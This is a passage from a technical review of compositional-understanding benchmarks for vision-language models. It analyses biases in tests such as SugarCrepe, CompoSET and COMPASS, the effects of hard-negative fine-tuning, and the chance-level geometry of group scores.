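| CREPE, negation | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| VL-CheckList, object | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
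| VL-CheckList, attribute | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relation | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

At least one of the blind models beat every version of CLIP in nine of the ten rows. They could do this without seeing the images because false captions such as "Sheep is hardwood" and "Olives and grape inside a plate" sound wrong on their own.

The comparison covers only CLIP models. BLIP scores 88% on ARO's attribution part, only about five points above the plausibility model's 82.6%.

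### How SugarCrepe repairs the captions

Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a replacement test based on COCO images and captions. They made its false captions in three steps.

1. ChatGPT rewrote each true caption, following worked examples and instructions to keep the result fluent and logical. For a replacement, it first picked out a word, then proposed a substitute, then wrote the new sentence.
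2. People compared the new captions with the images and removed those that were still true.
3. An automatic filter balanced the remaining items so that neither of the two text-only models could do better than chance.

For each item, the filter computes the plausibility score of the true caption minus that of the false one, $g_1$, and the same difference in grammar scores, $g_2$. It places the item at the point $(g_1,g_2)$ in a square divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Every cell has an opposite cell, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ both have the reverse sign. If one cell contains 40 items and its opposite contains 15, the filter keeps all 15 and a random 15 of the 40. After filtering, each item on which a text model scores the true caption higher is matched by another on which it scores the false caption higher by about the same amount. Both the plausibility model and the grammar model should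 therefore pick the true caption about 50% of the time.

The finished test has 7,512 items of seven types. In each item, the model chooses between one true and one false caption. The examples below are adapted from the instructions to ChatGPT, and the scores are percentages.

| Type | Items | Example of a change | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 1,652 | a man making pizzas → a woman | 90.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
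| Replace attribute | 788 | a blue bike → a red bike | 80.1 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replace relation | 1,406 | a table near the kitchen → far from it | 69.2 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Swap objects | 246 | a cat on a laptop next to a person → on a person next to a laptop | 61.4 | 67.5 | 99 |
| Swap attributes | 666 | pink shirt, blue umbrella → blue shirt, pink umbrella | 64.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Add object | 2,062 | an elephant → an elephant and a squirrel | 77.2 | 93.1 | 99 |
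| Add attribute | 692 | three people → three elderly people | 68.8 | 86.1 | 99 |

The two text models now scored between 49% and 50% on every type. CLIP did best when recognition was enough, such as when the false caption named an object that wasn't in the picture. It did worst on swaps, where both captions mention the same objects and attributes.

SugarCrepe also cast doubt on NegCLIP's gains. Hsieh and colleagues recreated the older kinds of false caption for COCO images, so that the old and new tests shared the same true captions, and then fine-tuned CLIP in several ways. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on swapped captions raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% on the old-style swaps, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

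Training on negated captions raised accuracy on older-style negation tests from 61.2% to 99.5%, but on SugarCrepe's replacements, swaps and additions the model scored within a point of one given ordinary fine-tuning. It had apparently learned that a caption containing "no" or "not" was the false one. SugarCrepe leaves out negation for this reason.

### When the reworded caption is still true

All these tests reward a model for giving edited captions a lower score, because every edited caption in them is false. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a hard positive to each item, so that every image has an original caption, a false edit and a true edit. They made 56,191 such items:

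- 28,748 come from ARO's attribution part. The true edit swaps the order of the phrases but keeps each attribute with its object, as in "the open door and the crouched cat".
- 27,443 come from VL-CheckList. Here the true edit replaces a word or phrase with a near-synonym from a handwritten list covering 14 relations and 24 attributes. "Cutting board next to pan" becomes "cutting board near pan", while the false edit is "cutting board far from pan".

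The usual score counts an item as correct if the original caption scores higher than the false edit. The stricter score requires both the original and a true rewording of it to score higher than the false edit. If the three captions are ranked at random, the false edit comes last one time in three, so chance accuracy falls from 50% to 33.3%, a loss of 16.7 points. Plain CLIP loses 14.9 points on replacements, less than a random model would, so its loss is not evidence of a special problem with rewording.

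Knowing which true caption ranks below the false edit is more informative. The table gives the results for replacements in percent. Its last column is calculated from the share of items on which Kamath and colleagues found that the false edit ranked between the two true captions. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on hard negatives with replaced words.

| | Original beats false edit | Both true captions beat it | Only the original beats it | Only the true edit beats it |
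|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 16.6 | 4.9 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 7.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 38.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained on true and false edits | 69.0 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 |

DAC-LLM scores highest on the usual test, 26 points above CLIP, but leads CLIP by only two points on the stricter score. In 38.7% of items it ranks the false edit above the true one while still preferring the original, and the reverse happens in only 1.4%. Its average similarity score was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false edits and 0.131 for true edits. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. If every edited caption in training is false, a model can succeed by detecting edits without learning which ones change the meaning.

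The evidence is strong for replacements but weak for swaps. For swaps, the last two columns would be nearly equal for all seven hard-negative models (14.2% and 12.2% for NegCLIP, for example), so there is no sign that they penalise the reworded caption in particular, possibly because reversing two phrases joined by "and" gives a sentence as ordinary as the original. Hard-negative training was not harmful overall, since five of the seven models beat plain CLIP on the stricter score for replacements, and six did for swaps.

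Some of the near-synonyms are questionable. For example, replacing "above" with "on top of" turns "cloud above hill" into "cloud on top of hill". But two expert annotators both ranked the captions as intended in 97 of 100 sampled replacement items, so poor synonyms can explain only a small part of the errors.

Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on both true and false edits, using a language model to write a true edit for each of 591,753 COCO captions. On the stricter score, this model got 58.0% on replacements and 61.1% on swaps, compared with 55.7% and 60.5% for their model trained only on false edits. True swaps alone didn't teach the model to accept true replacements, or vice versa.

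### What the 2025 audit found

SugarCrepe's filter guarantees only that two particular text models can't pick out the true caption. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 compositional tests and found that other text models could still do so. They describe four biases. False captions are often less plausible than true ones, often differ from them in length, and lack the style of the human-written COCO captions they are paired with. In tests with altered images, a model may also be able to tell a generated image from a real photograph.

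Their simplest blind baseline uses a language model, LLaMA2-13B, and picks the caption with the higher probability. Adding words nearly always lowers a caption's probability, so this rule works very well on SugarCrepe's "add" items, where the false caption is longer. They also compared captions by average log-probability per token, which is meant to remove the effect of length.

A stronger baseline is a captioning model that the researchers trained on web data, fine-tuned on COCO and then tested without images. These are the results on SugarCrepe in percent, beside the best CLIP result from Hsieh and colleagues:

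| Type | LLaMA, total | LLaMA, per token | Blind captioning model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.6 | 96.9 |
| Replace attribute | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 88.1 |
| Replace relation | 67.4 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 74.8 |
| Swap objects | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
| Swap attributes | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 | 74.9 |
| Add object | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.8 | 93.1 |
| Add attribute | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.3 | 86.1 |

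The blind captioning model beats all 17 CLIP models on five of the seven types. Its 16.3% for added objects is also a sign of bias, because reversing its choices would give about 84% accuracy. Averaged over the seven types, the captioning model scored 82.4%, against 72.9% for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The captioning model scored 79.0% before fine-tuning on COCO, so familiarity with COCO's style accounts for a few points.

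These figures don't show that CLIP itself relies on the text cues, since it would score higher if it made full use of them. But they do make improvements on SugarCrepe hard to interpret, including the five points that remained of the gain from training on swapped captions. Generative VLMs are particularly hard to assess with SugarCrepe because their language model may pick up the same cues.

Filtering again with more text models is unlikely to solve the problem. Udandarao and colleagues tested two models closely related to the grammar model that SugarCrepe's designers used. The original model averaged 52.7% on the finished test, but the related models reached 67.8% and 68.5%, and a larger language model reached 79.5%.

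They recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, either people or a machine, using more than one model if models filter the captions, and including several true or false captions per image. One of their examples is *SugarCrepe++* (2024), a set of 4,759 items by Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues. Like the hard-positive study, it tests how models respond to changes of wording as well as changes of meaning.

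Their last recommendation is to match several images and captions at once, as in Winoground's group score. A blind model, which scores captions without seeing the image, then gets 0%, however odd the captions are. It gives each caption the same score for both images, so it can't rank caption 1 above caption 2 for the first image and below it for the second, as the item requires. The drawbacks are that the group score also penalises a fixed preference for one image, and that each item again needs a second photograph.

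### Hard negatives in generative VLMs

Hsieh, Kamath and their co-authors fine-tuned only CLIP models. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned three generative VLMs in a controlled study: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B. The training data were 1,996 questions about spatial relations, colours, counts and part-whole relations, each with one right answer and two hard negatives. The training raised the right answer's probability and pushed it above the probabilities of the wrong answers.

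In the first version of the training, about 97% of the scored positions were placeholders for the image, so the answers hardly affected the loss. Both LLaVA models got worse on independent tests. The corrected version scored only the words of the answer, and its results varied by model. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training, averaged over three training runs. The first two columns cover new questions of the same kind as the training questions, once with the image and once with a plain grey image. The third covers the spatial questions of CV-Bench, an independent test, with the two options shown in both orders.

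| | Same kind of question | Same, without the image | CV-Bench, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5 → 51.1 | 39.2 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 60.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0 → 59.8 | 39.0 → 42.6 | 62.8 → 85.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2 → 52.6 | 45.9 → 48.8 | 63.8 → 69.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 fits the earlier account of NegCLIP. On the familiar kind of question, it improved more without the image than with it, so much of what it learned was about the text. LLaVA-NeXT doesn't fit that account, because its 23-point gain on CV-Bench depended on the image. Without the image, the LLaVA models' accuracy there stayed close to 50%. Familiarity with the question format can't explain most of the gain either, since training on spatial questions alone raised LLaVA-NeXT's score by 24.3 points, while training on the other three types of question raised it by only 3.3.

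Chodavarapu also trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right", then tested it on "above" and "below". The model kept about two-thirds of the gain. But the improvement hardly extended to true-or-false statements about spatial relations, where LLaVA-NeXT gained at most about three points and the other two models gained nothing.

The hard negatives may not have caused any of these gains. With one training run per method, LLaVA-1.5 reached 51.3% when trained on the right answers alone and 51.5% when the training also compared them with the wrong ones. This comparison can't show whether hard negatives helped LLaVA-NeXT, which had a much larger gain.

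The study therefore limits the earlier criticism of hard-negative fine-tuning, because at least one generative VLM learned something about images from such questions. Its experiments didn't pair true rewordings with false ones, so they neither confirm nor contradict the finding that such training leads models to reject true rewordings. The one related side effect it reports is the opposite tendency, to accept false statements. After training on questions that weren't only about spatial relations, LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to more than 90% of the true-or-false statements, about half of which were false.

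## CompoSET: tests that change one detail of the image

Adding a second image prevents a model from passing the test using the captions alone, but irrelevant differences between the images can still reveal the answer. Suppose the captions are "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog", and the first picture shows a street while the second shows a beach. A model that associates men chasing dogs with beaches can match the captions to the pictures correctly without detecting who is chasing whom.

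In their preprint *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) measured how much the paired images differ in five earlier tests, including Winoground. They resized the images to 512 × 512 pixels, blurred them slightly, and counted a pixel as changed if any of its colour values differed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, about 97% of pixels changed. Most pairs of unrelated photographs would probably give a similar figure, so it shows that the paired images don't share a scene, but not that models benefit from the differences. CompoSET makes each pair by changing only one detail of a picture.

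### Earlier tests with a second image

Two of the five tests use image generators. *ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 items in Winoground's format, with the colour words swapped. GPT-4V scored 72% on its main measure and LLaVA 42%. *BiVLC* (2024) adds a generated image to match each SugarCrepe-style false caption, so models can be tested on choosing the right image for a caption as well as the right caption for an image. People did about equally well at both, but models were worse at choosing images. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), models were still worse at choosing images on BiVLC and Winoground.

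MMVP, from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), uses pairs of existing images that CLIP confuses. The images in each pair have similar vectors in CLIP but different ones in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. The researchers wrote questions about the visible differences, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The MMVP-VLM variant uses captions instead of questions. Low CLIP scores on either version result partly from how the pairs were selected.

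*NaturalBench* (2024) has 10,000 human-verified samples and pairs each question with two images that require different answers. A model that ignores the image will give the same answer twice and get one wrong. Many of the 55 models tested often gave the same answer for both images, and even GPT-4o was far below people, who scored above 90%.

The What's Up benchmark, from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), already kept the scene fixed by using photographs of the same objects in different positions, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. All 18 models tested did poorly on it. A version of BLIP that came close to human accuracy on a standard question-answering test got only 56%. Only 11% of pixels change between paired images, but the benchmark covers just a few spatial relations between two objects.

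### Building CompoSET

CompoSET has 80 base scenes and 1,776 foils, at least 15 per scene and about 22 on average. An object detector found an average of 20.7 objects in a sample of the scenes, compared with 5.1 in Winoground's images. On average, 8.3% of pixels differ between a base image and its foil. Delisle and Perona made the items with two commercial models:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a description of a scene with many objects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew it.
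2. Claude compared the picture with the description, corrected the description, and proposed edits of 16 types.
3. The image model redrew the base picture for each edit, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
4. Claude wrote captions for both pictures at three lengths.

A short caption might be "a red metal tin", with "a blue metal tin" as the foil. The medium version adds "on the right side of the cart", and the long version describes more of the scene. Even the long captions fit within CLIP's 77-token limit.

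One of the two authors reviewed every foil and discarded 511 of 2,287, mostly because the picture and caption didn't match or because something else in the image had changed unintentionally. Foils that remove an object had the highest discard rate, 41%. The authors then had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unintended changes in 300 of the remaining pairs, and they confirmed two of the changes it flagged. This suggests an error rate of 0.67%, but the true rate could be higher, because people checked only the changes that Gemini flagged, and Gemini did badly when it had to choose between two such images in CompoSET.

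There was no second reviewer to measure agreement and no human score for comparison. All the pictures come from one image generator and all the captions are in English, so the results may not carry over to real photographs or other languages.

### How dual encoders scored

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders with Winoground's group score, and every one was below the 16.7% expected from random scores. The best, a large version of SigLIP-2, reached 13.9%. Even allowing for foils of the same scene being similar in difficulty, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was below 16%. These are group scores in percent for four of the models:

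| | CompoSET | Winoground | What's Up | MMVP-VLM | ColorSwap | BiVLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 4.4 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 47.2 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| DreamLIP | 13.7 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 53.9 |
| SigLIP-2 (SO400M) | 13.9 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 31.1 | 39.7 | 49.5 |

SigLIP-2 is well above chance on three of the older tests, while the small CLIP model is above chance only on BiVLC.

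NegCLIP, the version of CLIP fine-tuned on swapped captions, scored 2.6 points higher than the CLIP model in the table, which has the same architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning might have produced the same gain, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the swapped captions helped. Delisle and Perona conclude that training on swapped captions doesn't transfer to altered images, because NegCLIP scored slightly below another CLIP model, which got 7.8%. But that model divides images into smaller patches than NegCLIP does and learned from different data.

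The type of edit mattered more than the choice of model. This table gives group scores in percent, averaged over the three caption lengths:

| Edit | Foils | Example | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | SigLIP-2 (SO400M) | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a colour | 206 | red coat → blue coat | 20.4 | 36.2 | 52.4 |
| Swap two colours | 104 | red tin, blue bottle → blue tin, red bottle | 2.2 | 3.5 | 18.6 |
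| Change a material | 161 | wooden table → metal table | 1.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Swap two materials | 101 | wooden bowl, metal cup → metal bowl, wooden cup | 0.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Change an action | 101 | reading → writing | 7.9 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Change a state | 146 | full cup → empty cup | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Change a count | 100 | two cups → three cups | 1.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Remove an object | 104 | a bottle → no bottle | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
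| Move one object | 99 | mug left of the board → right of it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The 22 models scored between 17.2% and 52.4% when one colour changed (first row), but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when two objects swapped colours (second row). A swap leaves the same colours in the picture, so the gap is good evidence that the models are better at detecting colours than at binding them to objects.

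The exception is DreamLIP, which got 18.6% on colour swaps. Its developers trained it on 30 million images with detailed captions written by a generative VLM, and matched several short parts of each caption to the image separately. Detailed captions may help a model learn which colour belongs to which object. DreamLIP's 61.0% on ColorSwap, the highest of the 22 models by 16 points, supports this. But it scored only 3.0% on swapped materials, so it seems to have learned something about colours rather than binding in general. The models also differ in more than their captions, so a controlled test would need to train the same model with and without the detailed captions.

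DreamLIP's score also held up best on longer captions, where the edited words are a smaller part of the text. It scored 13.1% on the short captions and 13.7% on the long ones, while most of the other models lost two or three points between the shortest and the longest.

Some low scores in the table reflect problems other than binding. Seeing that an object such as a bottle is missing requires only recognition, yet the best of the 14 models with published results by edit type scored 2.9% on removed objects. The wording may partly explain this, since the foil captions contain "no bottle" or "but no bottle", and dual encoders are known to handle negation badly.

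### Do the encoders prefer the wrong assignment?

Delisle and Perona claim that the encoders must systematically prefer the wrong assignment, rather than guess, because their scores on colour swaps are so far below chance (16.7%). But a fixed preference for one caption or one image also pushes the group score below chance, as it did on Winoground.

In Delisle and Perona's own analysis of What's Up, for example, the small CLIP model chose "on" over "under" 92.2% of the time when "on" was right, but chose "under" only 22.3% of the time when "under" was right. It had a similar preference for "left of" over "right of". Over all the prepositions it was correct 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, but its group score in this analysis was 1.2%. They attribute this to a fixed preference for certain prepositions, and the same explanation could apply to colour swaps.

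ColorSwap is a more direct test because Zhu and colleagues also computed matching scores for it. CLIP-B16 had a group score of 12.0%, which is below chance. Its matching score was 77.7%, well above the 50% expected by chance, so it tended to score the right assignment of colours higher. On MMVP-VLM, its group score was 5.2% and its matching score was 72.6%.

There is also a geometric reason to expect very low group scores when two images are nearly identical. Let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be the image vectors and $d=t_1-t_2$ the difference between the caption vectors. Each image scores higher with its own caption if

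$$i_1\cdot d>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad i_2\cdot d<0$$

The plane at right angles to d must therefore pass between the two image vectors. Suppose the encoder knows nothing about the edit, so that d points in a random direction. If the angle between the image vectors is θ degrees, the plane passes between them with probability θ/180. In half of those cases the images are on the wrong sides, so the chance of passing is

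$$\frac{\theta}{360}$$

At 90 degrees, this formula gives the usual 25%. But the average cosine similarity between a CompoSET image and its foil in CLIP is 0.986, an angle of only 9.6 degrees. The chance of passing the caption comparisons is therefore about 2.7%, and the group score can't be higher than that. For two unrelated CompoSET scenes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.609, the formula gives 14.6%.

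This calculation is rough because real caption differences don't point in random directions, but it suggests that 16.7% is the wrong benchmark for a dual encoder on such similar images. An encoder with no knowledge of the edits would score slightly below the small CLIP model's 4.4% on CompoSET and about the same as its 2.2% on colour swaps, so CLIP could get these scores without preferring wrong answers. Such a preference isn't a natural explanation for its 0.5% on changed states either, because CLIP would have to systematically mistake full cups for empty ones.

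The geometry may also explain why all 22 models did better at choosing the image than the caption, the reverse of the pattern on BiVLC and Winoground. When two images are nearly identical, a model can only slightly favor one of them regardless of the caption. It can still favor one caption as strongly as before regardless of the image, while the evidence for the right pairing shrinks as the images become more alike. SigLIP-2 passed the image comparisons on 29.6% of items, somewhat above the usual 25%, and the caption comparisons on 24.5%.

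Matching scores would answer the question for CompoSET, but Delisle and Perona don't report them. SigLIP-2's published scores show only that the right pairings had the higher total in at least 40.2% of items (24.5 + 29.6 − 13.9), because the right pairings always have the higher total when an item passes either set of comparisons. The actual share could be well over half.

The models are still bad at the task. Someone who searches a collection for the red tin and then for the blue one will usually get at least one wrong picture, either because the model swaps the two or because it favors the same picture for both searches.

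### Whether the older scores came from the scene

Delisle and Perona argue that recent progress on compositional tests is probably an artefact of whole-scene differences between paired images. The high scores on BiVLC and ColorSwap fit this explanation, but the Winoground results don't. About 97% of pixels also change between Winoground's paired images, yet all 22 models scored below chance on it.

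An earlier test that is missing from their comparison is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *VisMin*, made 2,084 items in which the two images are meant to differ in only one object, attribute, count or spatial relation. Most of the object and attribute edits started from real photographs of everyday scenes, and an image model repainted just the relevant region. These are group scores in percent:

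| | Object | Attribute | Count | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 67.5 | 55.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 46.8 |
| People | 83.1 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 76.2 |

The small CLIP model scored 55.1% on attributes in VisMin, but on CompoSET it scored 20.4% for changed colours and less than 7% for changed patterns, materials and shapes. Keeping the scene fixed therefore isn't enough to bring a dual encoder's score below chance. CompoSET's edits may be harder to detect because its scenes are crowded, with a changed tin being one of about twenty objects. VisMin may also be too easy, because it used LLaVA to remove images in which LLaVA couldn't confirm the edit. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, so this filter probably favoured edits that CLIP can detect. On spatial relations, CLIP scored below 1% on both tests.

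A tester could measure the effect of the scene by keeping CompoSET's captions and drawing the second picture in a different setting. If scores rose, whole-scene differences would be the likely reason. The existing comparison can't isolate this effect because the tests also differ in their captions, edits and number of objects.

People's group scores on VisMin were only 76% to 86%, even though at least four of five annotators had approved every item at each stage of review. A perfect score on CompoSET may therefore be unrealistic, particularly since only one person reviewed its items.

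CompoSET shows the value of testing many foils per scene. Delisle and Perona found that 94.7% of the variation in success rates was between foils of the same scene, and only 5.3% was between scenes. With one foil per scene, you can't tell whether a model failed because the scene was confusing or because it missed that particular edit.

### Generative models and position bias

Delisle and Perona also tested three commercial generative VLMs on 200 of the items. Instead of computing similarities, they had each model make four choices per item: the better caption for each image, and the better image for each caption. The results in percent were:

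| | Group score | Both images right | Both captions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 71.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 16.0 | 64.5 |

A model may have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. In choices between two images, Gemini scored 76.5% when the right image came first and 30.0% when it came second. The average is about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the higher score came mostly from favouring the first option. Haiku favoured the second option. To cancel the bias, Delisle and Perona repeated every choice with the options in reverse order and averaged the results.

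They give no chance level for this procedure, and the 16.7% for dual encoders doesn't apply. That figure assumes four similarity scores that are all compared with one another. Four independent two-way choices are all correct with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=\tfrac1{16}=6.25\%$$

The repetition makes the chance level uncertain. A model can be right in one order and wrong in the other, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains how this counts towards the group score. If the model had to be right in both orders, random answers would pass one item in 256. If each order were scored separately and the two results averaged, chance would still be 1/16, or 6.25%. Gemini's 12.0% and Haiku's 13.0% are below 16.7% but about twice 6.25%.

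Gemini's overall group score of 12.0% may also be wrong, because it is lower than all three of the model's group scores by caption length: 15.9% for short captions, 19.7% for medium and 13.6% for long. With equal weights, those three scores average 16.4%. The other two models' scores by length are consistent with their totals.

Gemini and Haiku were much worse at choosing images than captions. Awal and colleagues found the same pattern in several generative VLMs on VisMin. When the changed detail was an object, InternVL1.5 scored 95% at choosing captions and 40% at choosing images. They suspect that these models had too little training with more than one image at a time. If so, group scores on CompoSET are low partly because models have difficulty comparing two pictures in one prompt. A tester could avoid this by showing one picture at a time and asking whether the caption fits.

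Three open generative VLMs, scored by caption likelihood, had even more trouble with the image comparisons. Qwen2-VL passed the caption comparisons on 36.5% of items but the image comparisons on only 0.5%, because some images raise the probability of both captions, regardless of which one is true.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 42.5% is well above chance under either scoring rule and about three times the best dual encoder's score, though the ratio is inexact because the methods differ. The model may also have had an advantage because it proposed the edits and wrote the captions, and edits it can easily describe may be easier for it to recognise. Testing it on captions written by people or by another developer's model would show how much of its lead depends on this.

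## COMPASS: which part of compositional understanding fails

When a dual encoder picks the wrong one of two long captions, it may have recognised every object and colour but gone wrong when it had to consider them together, or it may have missed one of them. The mistake alone doesn't show which happened. Remedies such as NegCLIP are based on the assumption that the first problem is the important one. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMPASS, a test designed to separate the two.

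### A caption and its parts

COMPASS uses 5,000 images from Visual Genome and their scene graphs, which list the objects, attributes and relations in each image. ARO also drew on these graphs. A program picks connected elements from a graph, and GPT-4o mini turns them into a caption. For example, the caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five elements: three objects, one attribute and one relation. Each element also has a false caption that changes only that element, for example from "sofa" to "chair".

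The program then splits the caption into single-fact captions and makes the same changes to them. "There is a sofa in the image" is paired with "There is a chair in the image", and "There is a dark brown sofa" is paired with "There is a white sofa".

A model passes the whole if the true caption scores higher than all its false versions. It passes the parts if every single-fact caption scores higher than its own false version. For an image I and a caption c with N elements and single-fact captions $d_1,\dots,d_N$, the integration gap is

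$$\Delta=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[s(I,d_i)>s(I,\tilde d_i)\big]-\mathbf 1\big[s(I,c)>s(I,\tilde c_i)\text{ for all }i\big]$$

where s is the similarity score, a tilde marks a false version, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the caption is "There is a dark brown sofa. There is a ceiling." and the model gives it a score of 0.30. The other scores, also invented, are these:

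| Change | False version of the whole | True part | False part |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa → chair | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| dark brown → white | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ceiling → staircase | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The model gets all three parts right but the full caption wrong, because it scores the version with a white sofa higher, at 0.31. The gap for this caption is 1 − 0 = 1. If the model had also scored the white sofa higher in the short caption, the gap would be 0. Averaging over many captions gives a gap in percentage points.

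### The integration gap

Gandhi and colleagues tested seven models that compare one image vector with one caption vector. CE-CLIP, like NegCLIP, is a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives. These are the average gaps over all caption lengths, in percentage points:

| | Objects and attributes | Objects and relations | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 2.39 | 17.56 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 12.65 | 8.64 | 2.61 |
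| PE-CLIP | 0.94 | 2.69 | 1.97 |
| BLIP-L | 1.19 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 11.94 | 7.31 | 5.34 |
| NegCLIP | −2.70 | 5.54 | 3.75 |
| CE-CLIP | −20.27 | −4.96 | −5.66 |

Most gaps are positive but small. The largest, OpenCLIP's 17.56, comes from unusually high scores on the parts. With 12 elements, OpenCLIP still passes all the parts 21.9% of the time, while the other six models do so 4.6% to 9.8% of the time.

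The next table shows how captions with objects and attributes get harder as they get longer. The scores are percentages, and the last two columns assume that every caption gets an independent random score.

| Elements | SigLIP 2, whole | SigLIP 2, parts | CE-CLIP, whole | CE-CLIP, parts | Random, whole | Random, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
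| 4 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 31.6 | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 36.9 | 44.2 | 20.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 7.9 | 19.2 | 26.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 0.02 |

As captions grow from 2 to 12 elements, SigLIP 2's score on the whole caption falls by 51 points and its score on the parts falls by 46. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of joint reasoning explains only some of the decline. Much of the rest occurs because a caption with 12 elements gives the model 12 chances to fail. If errors on different parts were independent, SigLIP 2's scores would imply an accuracy of 81% per part for the shortest captions and 87% for the longest. The falling score on the parts therefore doesn't show that individual parts became harder to recognise.

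The chance baseline for the gap isn't zero either. Random scores pass the whole with probability 1/(N + 1) and the parts with probability 1/2^N, so the gap is about −14 points for four elements.

A positive gap shows that the surrounding words interfere with a model's judgement of one element. This is narrower than binding, and a gap of zero is no evidence that a model can bind. The replacement for an element never appears in the image's scene graph, so a model that recognises everything in the picture can reject every false caption without knowing what belongs to what. In the word-sum encoder from the first section, replacing one word changes the caption vector by the same amount in a long caption as in a short one. The encoder therefore passes the whole exactly when it passes all the parts, apart from the effect of scaling vectors to length one. Its gap would be about zero, although it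 can't bind at all.

Gandhi and colleagues interpret the negative gaps of CE-CLIP and NegCLIP as a sign that the models' training improved joint reasoning. The hard-positive study found that models trained on hard negatives partly learn to detect edited captions. This could also explain the gaps, because an edit may be easier to detect in a full description than in "There is a chair in the image".

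COMPASS can't rule this out, because nobody checked its false captions by hand, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't run a blind baseline. Instead, they used the language model GPT-2 to measure how predictable each caption was. The distributions for true and false captions overlapped almost completely for changed objects and attributes, and somewhat less for changed relations. But this comparison pools all captions, so it could miss false captions that are consistently a little less fluent than their originals.

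### Skill load

The second half of COMPASS keeps the number of false captions at four, which removes the problem of extra chances to fail. All four change the same kind of element. Gandhi and colleagues then fit a linear model of the share of correct choices:

$$\text{share correct}=\alpha+\beta_O n_O+\beta_A n_A+\beta_R n_R$$

Here $n_O$, $n_A$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations in the caption. If $\beta_A$ is −3 when the false captions change attributes, each further attribute costs three percentage points. They call this effect of an element's own kind self-load, and the effect of the other kinds cross-load. The table gives the range of coefficients over the seven models for captions with all three kinds of element:

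| False captions change | Each further object | Each further attribute | Each further relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| an object | −3.55 to −1.76 | +0.65 to +1.25 | +0.81 to +3.72 |
| an attribute | +0.20 to +2.60 | −4.13 to −2.57 | −3.71 to +0.50 |
| a relation | −1.08 to +2.31 | −1.32 to +2.31 | −7.13 to −1.65 |

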